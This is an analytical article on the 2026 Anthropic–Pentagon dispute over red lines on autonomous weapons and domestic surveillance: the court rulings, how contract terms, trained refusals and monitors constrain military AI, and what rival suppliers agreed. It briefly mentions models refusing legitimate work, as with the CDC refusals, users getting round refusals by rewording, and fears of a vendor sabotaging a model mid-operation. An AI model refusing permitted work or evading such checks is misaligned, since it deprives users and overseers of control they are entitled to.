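# Company red lines and public rules for military AI: the debate after the Anthropic–Pentagon injunction

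## The dispute and what the courts decided

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, or the Department of War in the administration's usage and in the court papers) buys general-purpose AI models from private companies under usage policies, the contract terms that restrict what a customer may do with a model. In early 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, refused to let the department use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Fully autonomous weapons are those that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analysing data about Americans in bulk, without suspicion of each person. The department wanted terms with no limits beyond existing law. When Anthropic would not agree, the government declared the company a risk to national security and ordered federal agencies to stop using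 its products, and Anthropic sued.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon started a debate about who should set the limits on military AI. Some commentators welcomed Anthropic's red lines, the uses of its AI that it refuses to permit for any customer. Others answered that limits on an army should come from public rules, meaning the statutes, regulations, military directives and treaties made by accountable public bodies. Between March and September 2026, two federal courts issued four main rulings in the dispute, two for Anthropic and two against it.

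### From contract to blacklist

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California half of the litigation, laid out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military usage policy was looser than its commercial one, allowing military users to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but it had always included both red lines.

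In autumn 2025, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on a Pentagon platform called GenAI.mil. The Pentagon made a new request that Anthropic remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Pentagon and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued largely on technical grounds. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and it thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. He also offered, more than once, to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it preferred another vendor.

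On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made the Pentagon's bargaining position department policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under a heading that ended "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a department-wide rule, which is harder to get than a favourable clause. The argument also became public, as Amodei published a long essay that month calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI inside democracies, and newspapers began to report on the negotiations.

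Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military's systems and the second that it was indispensable to them. Lin later treated the pairing as evidence against the government.

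Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

The government responded on social media the next afternoon. At 3:47 p.m. President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies, like the Pentagon, that already relied on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would bar a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting. Several agencies cut off access within hours. The formal determination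 followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing "I think we are very close here."

### Two statutes behind one label

A supply chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it bars the supplier from defence work as a contractor or subcontractor. Hegseth based his finding on two laws, which is the main reason the dispute went to two courts. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole power to review exclusions under 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Challenges to a designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 go to an ordinary federal trial court, and Anthropic chose the one in San Francisco. It filed in both courts on 9 March.

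Sections 3252 and 4713 are very similar, but their differences matter. Judge Gregory Katsas examined § 4713 in the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (25 September 2026), and Lin examined § 3252 in August.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence policy act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
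| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| The conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating an information technology product |
| Steps before exclusion | Consult officials; find in writing that exclusion is necessary and nothing less intrusive will do; explain this to Congress | Make the same written finding; give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, unless an urgent security interest justifies doing so afterwards |
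| Court | Federal trial court | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
| Outcome so far | Lin ruled the designation unlawful on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September |

The government had an easier case under § 4713 because that definition covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, which could mean almost anyone in the industry, including an outspoken vendor. The other definition refers to an adversary who might subvert a system, which suggests a foreign intelligence service. But both definitions also include "sabotage" and "maliciously," so one could argue that Congress meant hostile acts in both.

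### The first round, in March and April

Lin ruled first. On 26 March she granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks an action while the case continues. To get one, a party must show, among other things, that it will probably win the case. Lin found that Anthropic probably would, both on its constitutional claims and on its challenge to the designation. Her order barred the agencies from carrying out the president's directive, Hegseth's directive and the § 3252 designation. She delayed its effect for seven days so that the government could appeal. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay.

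Lin later said the injunction put everyone back where they had stood on 27 February, before the two social media posts. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means.

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case proceeded. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Katsas and Neomi Rao did not decide whether the designation was lawful, but they agreed to hear the case quickly. They weighed a limited risk of financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as described in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

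By mid-April Anthropic had won in one court and lost in the other, but the two rulings did not conflict. MeriTalk reported that the remaining label kept contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. Civilian agencies could keep using them because Lin had blocked the orders telling them to stop.

### Lin's judgment of 27 August

By summer the government had filed the documents behind its decision, and both sides asked Lin for summary judgment, which a judge may grant without a trial when there is no real dispute about the key facts. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything.

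The whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the outcome. Michael described a risk that grew during the contract talks. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law", asked for an approval role in operational decisions, used the talks for publicity, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also wrote that, during active military operations, the company's leadership had questioned a use of Claude that the existing contract clearly allowed. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model in the middle of a war.

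Lin relied mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing people for what they say. Under the test she applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and the government then had to prove that it would have done the same anyway. As evidence of motive, she cited both the posts, which attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's complaints about the press. She also considered the timing significant because Anthropic had kept both restrictions for two years while the Pentagon praised its work and cleared it for classified projects, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the disagreement had become public.

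The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not accept this, partly because the government had said in another filing that it was worried about secret tampering with the model in advance, "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, signing the contract would not have removed that risk, and it is hard to attribute the government's concern entirely to the refusal to sign. A defender of the Pentagon could still answer that a refusal is evidence of how a supplier might behave later, whatever it eventually signs.

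Lin also held that the government violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process by acting without first telling the company its reasons or giving it a chance to respond. She thought a response would have mattered. Michael mistakenly feared that Anthropic could shut down its model during an operation. The company cannot access a model once it runs on Pentagon systems, and by summer the government no longer claimed that it could.

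She read § 3252 as applying to "covert acts or hacks", not to a supplier's open position on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

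Lin also found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. Besides the Defense Production Act threat and the "very close" email, she cited the government's talks with Anthropic from April onwards about Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had withheld from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. Officials who believed Anthropic might sabotage its software would presumably keep that model away from their systems.

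Lin ruled against Anthropic on some points. She rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. The estimate that Anthropic would lose "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue if the measures returned comes from the company itself. The government pointed to Anthropic's strong growth in the spring, but Lin gave that little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Her reasoning is reasonable, but the injunction also means that nobody has observed what the full ban would cost.

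Much of the judgment rests on how badly the government prepared its case. Lin would have had a harder decision if officials had documented a technical concern before announcing a ban, or had limited the ban to the systems that worried them. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) noted the day after the ruling that an appeal was likely.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of 25 September

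The Washington judges had hinted at their views at oral argument on 19 May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Henderson said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Katsas said that whatever the Pentagon knew about the Claude model it was running, it would need a replacement within months that would be "totally different from the AI of today". In June the court joined a second petition from Anthropic, No. 26-1162, to the original No. 26-1049.

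The panel upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, with Katsas writing for himself and Rao. They held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed the kind of risk § 4713 covers. Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits it builds restrictions into Claude, and that those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed.

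Lin had considered similar episodes and given them little weight. The refusals she discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude instead of the government version, and Anthropic worked to fix them. In her account, the operational dispute amounted to a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to the disputed use. These past incidents seem to be weak grounds for excluding a supplier. Katsas's worry about future models is more serious, since a buyer cannot fully inspect how a large model will behave, though Lin pointed out that this is true of every company's models.

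The majority also rejected the due process claim, finding that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly, explained its decision and then given the company a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. Lin considered a hearing after the exclusion insufficient unless there was real urgency.

The sharpest disagreement was over free speech. Law professor Eugene Volokh reproduces the majority's reasoning in *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026). Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract and sought more. Negotiations continued even after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when Anthropic finally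 refused the "all lawful uses" term, so Katsas concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

Lin reasoned that Anthropic had kept its restrictions for two years without suffering for it, so the restrictions alone could not explain the punishment. Katsas reasoned the same way about Anthropic's speech. Neither argument settles the matter, because the Pentagon's new demand and the public row came within a few months of each other. The demand came first, which supports Katsas's account of why relations broke down. But a failed negotiation explains a cancelled contract much better than it explains a ban across civilian agencies or an order to private firms to stop dealing with Anthropic. Only Lin had to rule on those wider measures. She also required the government to show that it would have acted anyway, whereas Katsas required Anthropic to prove the cause.

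Henderson dissented. According to Volokh, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the exclusion and so never reached the free speech question.

### The rehearing petition

Both final rulings can remain in effect, at least for now, because the D.C. Circuit has no authority over a trial court in California, whose decisions are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. For defence work, though, the § 4713 ruling in practice takes away most of what Anthropic won from Lin, because the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep the company out.

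On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Its lawyers, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), argue that the majority's reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". They add that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while the legislative history suggests that Congress had a different kind of threat in mind. He grants that such history does not decide a case by itself.

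In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full D.C. Circuit will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast. The petition was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

### What the judges left undecided

Lin began the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* by describing "an important public debate". Anthropic says that Claude is not ready for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance and wants the government to agree not to use it for them. The Pentagon says that it, and not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Lin and the D.C. Circuit judges ruled on whether two procurement laws and the Constitution allowed the government to punish Anthropic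 or exclude it for its position. They did not decide who should set limits on military AI or what those limits should be.

Even in the judgment most favourable to Anthropic, Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Therefore, even if Anthropic won completely in both courts, the Pentagon could still drop Claude and buy from a supplier that accepts all lawful uses.

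## What a company's contract terms can bind a military to

The Pentagon was free to change supplier, and even while it was still using Claude, Anthropic's restrictions constrained it only weakly. Announcing a red line has no effect on a military network unless the company also gets the customer to sign a contract term, trains the model to refuse, or installs software that blocks the request. Commentators often treat these as the same thing, which causes much of the argument about whether Anthropic held a "veto" over the military.

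### Terms, training and technical blocks

A contract term is a promise, and if the customer breaks it, the model still works as well as before. The supplier can only complain, sue or end the contract. A developer can also train a model to decline certain requests, and the model keeps that tendency on any network. Such refusals are unreliable, since users can sometimes get round them by rewording a request, and models also refuse things they should do. A technical block is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can stop them, but it protects the company's limits only if the company controls it.

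Anthropic has more than a contract to enforce its usage policy on ordinary commercial Claude, according to the Northern District of California's August order. The military used a different version, Claude Gov, and Judge Lin found that its usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. After delivery, it could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it off. Claude Gov did run a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores.

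Anthropic offered this evidence to show that it could not sabotage Claude during a war. It is equally good evidence that Anthropic could not have enforced its red lines. It is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's charge that the company wanted to "seize veto power" over military operations. The closest thing to support for that charge is a declaration by Michael, who said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. That would have given Anthropic a say in a live operation, but only where the Pentagon wanted to do something it had agreed not to do. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any other role in operational decisions.

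Training did not fill the gap. The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* reports that Anthropic was already retraining Claude Gov to accept work that Claude usually refuses, such as handling classified information. An intelligence analyst has little use for a model that refuses such work, but the retraining also meant that the military version had fewer built-in refusals than the public one.

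The Pentagon also sought fewer restrictions in the models themselves. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, points out that Hegseth went beyond contract language in his January memorandum and told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which she reads as covering safety systems built into the product. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a similar request in contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One document contained a request for OpenAI to provide a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the clause and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation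 hours later. It is fairly clear that the Pentagon asked for such a model, even though it is unclear what OpenAI signed. If a military agrees to a ban but gets a model that almost never refuses, the ban depends on the military keeping its promise.

### What the two restrictions covered

Outside the two red lines, Anthropic's military policy was permissive. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, and it did not bar the Pentagon from using Claude to help kill people or spy on foreigners.

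Public accounts word the two bans differently. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a company spokesperson described "hard limits around fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance". In The Argument's version, Claude may not be used for mass surveillance of Americans "on American soil", or to make kill decisions directly without a human involved in authorising them. The differences could matter a good deal, because a ban limited to American soil would not protect an American living in Berlin. A rule that a human must authorise each kill is also stricter than a rule against weapons that nobody supervises.

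#### The drone swarm

Early in 2026, while negotiating over the red lines, Anthropic entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026), which NDTV carried in full, drew on unnamed sources. One source said that Claude would have translated a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinated the fleet, but would not have handled autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. People could have monitored the system and stopped it. Anthropic also wanted a joint research programme with the Pentagon on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon chose other bids.

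On that description, the proposal did not cross the line, because turning "search the valley" into flight instructions is not choosing whom to attack. But the contest had five phases, and the later ones called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and ultimately "launch to termination". The source said a human could stop the system, but a weapon that picks and attacks targets unless somebody intervenes still meets the definition of a fully autonomous weapon, because it acts without further human action. It is unclear whether the ban would apply if Claude steered the drones and another company's software picked the targets.

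Google withdrew from the same contest on 11 February, after the Pentagon had accepted its proposal, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records that Bloomberg reviewed tied the decision to an internal ethics review. The withdrawal suggests that companies with similar stated limits can apply them differently. It doesn't show that Google was stricter overall, because Google later signed a looser agreement for classified work than its rivals did.

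#### Targets that a human approves

Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, a military intelligence and targeting platform built by the contractor Palantir. Proposing targets does not cross Anthropic's red line so long as a person decides whether to strike, and the company has never said that it does.

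None of the public versions of Anthropic's restriction sets a minimum time for a person's decision or specifies what the operator must know about a target. An officer could approve a long list of machine-generated targets without looking into any of them, which would comply with the wording but defeat its purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes the group's white paper, which argues that without at least a few seconds to think, the operator "can collapse into a rubber-stamping function".

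#### Bought location data

Government agencies can buy phone location records from companies. An agency that used Claude to search the movements of millions of Americans for suspicious patterns would be analysing data in bulk without suspicion of each person. That would cross the red line even if the purchase was legal, and it is the clearest difference between the red line and "all lawful uses". Purchased data also illustrates Amodei's point that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do, because each record reveals little until a machine combines it with thousands of others.

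A ban on mass surveillance is harder to apply when the agency has a narrower aim. It might search a bulk dataset for one named suspect, or study phones near a foreign base and pick up some American visitors. The ban is also hard to apply to public posts. An article in Lawfare suggests that AI analysis of publicly available information "might be exactly what intelligence agencies need" to find genuine threats. Anthropic also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and a ban on mass surveillance does not obviously cover unintended collection.

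### Finding out about a breach

Even with perfect contract wording, Anthropic could have enforced its terms only if it learned that the Pentagon had broken them. A week before the relationship collapsed, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) raised the question of how anyone would check that the Pentagon was complying with agreed terms, "or even with the law". Anthropic could not check this for Claude Gov. A strike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 schoolchildren, and when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in it, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The strike would not necessarily have breached either red line, but a supplier that cannot tell whether the military used its model at all cannot tell whether the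 military used it in a forbidden way.

A supplier that cannot see for itself how the military uses its product has to ask, and asking proved risky for Anthropic. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's comment about one operation among his reasons for calling the company a threat, and the D.C. Circuit counted that dispute in the Pentagon's favour. Lin thought that asking "probing questions" does not make a vendor a potential adversary, but other suppliers may well decide it is safer not to ask.

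### Getting a court to enforce the term

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, doubts that a supplier could do much even with proof. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that objects to the government's conduct must usually keep performing and seek a remedy later, normally money. Anthropic's $200 million award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of deal outside the main procurement rules and their standard dispute process. The supplier in such a deal has only the remedies it negotiated. Much of the military's use of Claude also ran through Palantir, so some of the rights depended on a separate contract between Palantir and Anthropic.

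The supplier could cancel the contract, but that withdraws the technology altogether and comes after the misuse has happened. Cancelling might not even be possible. Tillipman cites the Washington Post's report that if Anthropic tried to pull out, the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude running until it had a replacement. Trump also threatened Anthropic, in a post on 27 February, with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out.

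Gantt (2026), in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, adds that federal courts would be "deeply reluctant" to stop a president from using AI in military operations. Neither court in the Anthropic litigation considered a breach of the usage policy, so this remains a prediction. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to interfere with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, which supports it. Judges will sometimes act, as Lin did when she blocked a presidential directive, but her order left the Pentagon free to choose its own tools. An order to stop using a particular model for a particular kind of operation would intrude much further. Gantt is probably right that no judge would issue one quickly, and a late order would be almost useless in a targeting dispute.

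### Whether the company will keep its own line

Gantt, a law student at Harvard, also argues that contractual limits are fragile because they depend on the people who run the company. He says a company can quietly rewrite its terms whenever its chief executive or board changes, or whenever the terms become too expensive, and the public cannot stop it. Americans who think a red line protects them from AI surveillance therefore depend, he concludes, on the current preferences of Anthropic's leadership.

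Gantt's main evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for deciding when its models are too dangerous to release. He describes version 3.0 as "stripped-down" and quotes Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also cites the company's June 2026 filing to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion. He thinks directors who owe duties to shareholders will find it hard to justify a red line that costs the company money.

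The first half of this is persuasive, with one qualification. The scaling policy and the red lines are different commitments. Anthropic loosened the first under pressure from competitors and held to the second under a direct threat from the government. But during the same negotiations it gave up most of its other military restrictions, which it had also once thought worth writing down. Its competitors have moved further. OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses outright until 2024, according to The Intercept. Google removed a pledge against weapons and surveillance work from its AI principles in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*. So the industry's limits have mostly weakened over a few years.

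The point about shareholders is weaker. American law generally gives directors wide latitude over business strategy, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. An investor would struggle to win a lawsuit over a refused defence contract. But investors can still sell their shares or press for new directors, which puts pressure on a company that depends on public markets. The listing therefore makes a retreat somewhat more likely, though not legally required. Congress can also change a statute, but its members have to vote on the change in public.

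### What the replacements signed

By September 2026 the Pentagon had largely stopped needing Anthropic. Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The figure is his own, and he had good reason to present the change as a success. In February an official had conceded to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses. That lead seems to have delayed Anthropic's replacement by a matter of months. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Having several models will make it easier for the Pentagon to drop the next supplier that objects.

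The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies in May: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All the deals cover "lawful operational use". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's "any lawful purpose". Public information about the limits in these deals varies widely.

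| Supplier | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance of Americans | What the supplier can see or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, military policy to early 2026 | Barred | Mass surveillance barred | Nothing once it had delivered the model |
| OpenAI, February 2026, amended in March | Model may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought personal data | Runs its own safety software in the cloud, with cleared staff involved |
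| Google, April 2026 | "Should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight | Same sentence, same wording | No view of classified use; adjusts safety settings at the government's request |
| Most of the others, May 2026 | Little published beyond "lawful operational use" | Little published | Little published |

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the ban on Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the two red lines that Anthropic had defended and adds a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. The company claimed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

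The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than that claim. It allows "all lawful purposes", then rules out independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This mostly repeats the Pentagon's existing duties. If department policy allowed some weapon to fire without human control, the sentence would not stop OpenAI's model from directing it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would make no difference. The published text does date the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons to 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control has no date, and Tillipman notes that nobody outside can judge how the contract holds to today's rules without seeing the full agreement.

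The first version of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but it was unclear whether that covered data the government had bought. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March that explicitly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI's amended wording is therefore clearer than any public version of Anthropic's on the location data case.

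Two phrases weaken the surveillance ban. It applies "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as letting the government decide what it means. It also covers only intentional surveillance, so an agency could describe information about Americans as a by-product of some other task. OpenAI also says the Pentagon "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services, but neither of the two clauses OpenAI published contains that promise. The Intercept (2026) criticised the company's "muddled messaging" about these additions at the time.

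OpenAI has a better argument in how it delivers the model. It says that it runs the system in the cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, and can check for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. If so, it can see and block uses that Anthropic could not. This is the most substantial protection in any of the published deals. But it is unclear what happens when the software blocks a lawful request, and Hegseth's memorandum suggests that the Pentagon would expect the request to go through. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he hoped the government would keep working with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests that he was relying on the government's patience rather than on a right.

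OpenAI also argues that its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons because they would need the model on board and the contract allows only cloud deployment. But a model in a data centre could pick a target and send the instruction to the weapon by radio, as long as the link held. OpenAI's technology featured in two of the winning drone-swarm bids. In the one Bloomberg reviewed, it was part of "mission control", turning voice commands into instructions. That use may be harmless, but it shows that software can direct drones without being installed on them.

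Outsiders cannot check most of this. The contract documents that The Intercept obtained include an amendment to OpenAI's deal, dated 27 February, but the government blacked out its entire section on "System Oversight". The documents on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, which may have one.

#### Google and the rest

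Google's April agreement was more favorable to the Pentagon. Under its terms, as reported by The Next Web, the Pentagon "should not" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" reads like advice. The condition about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case mass surveillance with a supervisor would be acceptable. The agreement's one advantage over the other published terms is that it explicitly mentions target selection.

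The contract then denies Google any right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to The Information's account of the text, cited in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Axios quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calling the restrictions "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 580 Google employees had already urged the company to refuse all classified work because it could not see what happens on classified networks. Their reasoning was sound, given what Lin later found about Claude Gov.

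The public knows very little about the contract terms of most of the remaining firms. One of the May contractors said its agreement requires human oversight in certain situations, according to the Altoona Mirror (2026). Whether that requirement meaningfully limits the military depends on which situations it covers and how much oversight it requires.

### Regulation by contract

Tillipman calls this arrangement "regulation by contract", meaning that the rules for military AI increasingly come from deals between the government and individual vendors instead of from statutes or regulations. She objects partly to the process, because contracts lack the public deliberation and staying power of legislation and bind only the parties that signed them. For example, OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but Google signed weaker ones two months later. A soldier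 with access to both companies' models might face different limits depending on which one they used.

When a contract forbids only what the law forbids, officials also get to interpret the law as they use the system, and the supplier can dispute their interpretation only months or years later. Tillipman accepts that the Constitution and the surveillance statutes apply whatever a contract says, but she is concerned that officials and vendors are now working out in private how those laws apply to new AI capabilities.

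Contracts can change faster than legislation usually does. OpenAI and the Pentagon closed the apparent gap on purchased data within days of the first announcement. But they made the change in response to a public outcry, without formal review, and the public learned of it through Altman's social media posts. The parties could undo it just as quickly, and on a classified contract they might not have to tell anyone. The Pentagon also wants to narrow what vendors can negotiate. Hegseth's memorandum makes "any lawful use" the default for the military, and the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a similar clause. If officials apply these policies strictly, vendors will have little room to set limits by contract.

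### What a weak limit can still do

A contract term that nobody can reliably enforce may still change how people behave, just as laws against fraud are useful without stopping all fraud. Officials who wanted to use Claude for mass surveillance would have had to break a written agreement and get analysts, contractors and lawyers to go along with it. Any of them might have objected or talked to a journalist or a member of Congress, and a clear term gives such a person a written rule to cite. OpenAI's arrangement adds employees with security clearances who could notice a breach, although secrecy rules would limit what they could say in public.

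There is decent evidence that a company's limit can make a dispute public and expensive. Anthropic's refusal led to months of litigation and forced the Pentagon to replace a model that one of its officials had called hard to replace quickly. It also put the government's internal reasoning on the court docket, and the backlash helped improve OpenAI's wording on surveillance.

But all of those effects came from an open refusal to sign new terms, so they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if the Pentagon signed a restriction and then secretly broke it. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force since 2024, and nothing in the public record shows whether they ever prevented a use of Claude that the Pentagon wanted. Publicity is a check on a government that demands the removal of a limit, but if the government keeps the limit in the contract and ignores it on a classified network, that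 check depends on someone inside finding out and being willing to speak.

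## Does a company's refusal show that public rules failed?

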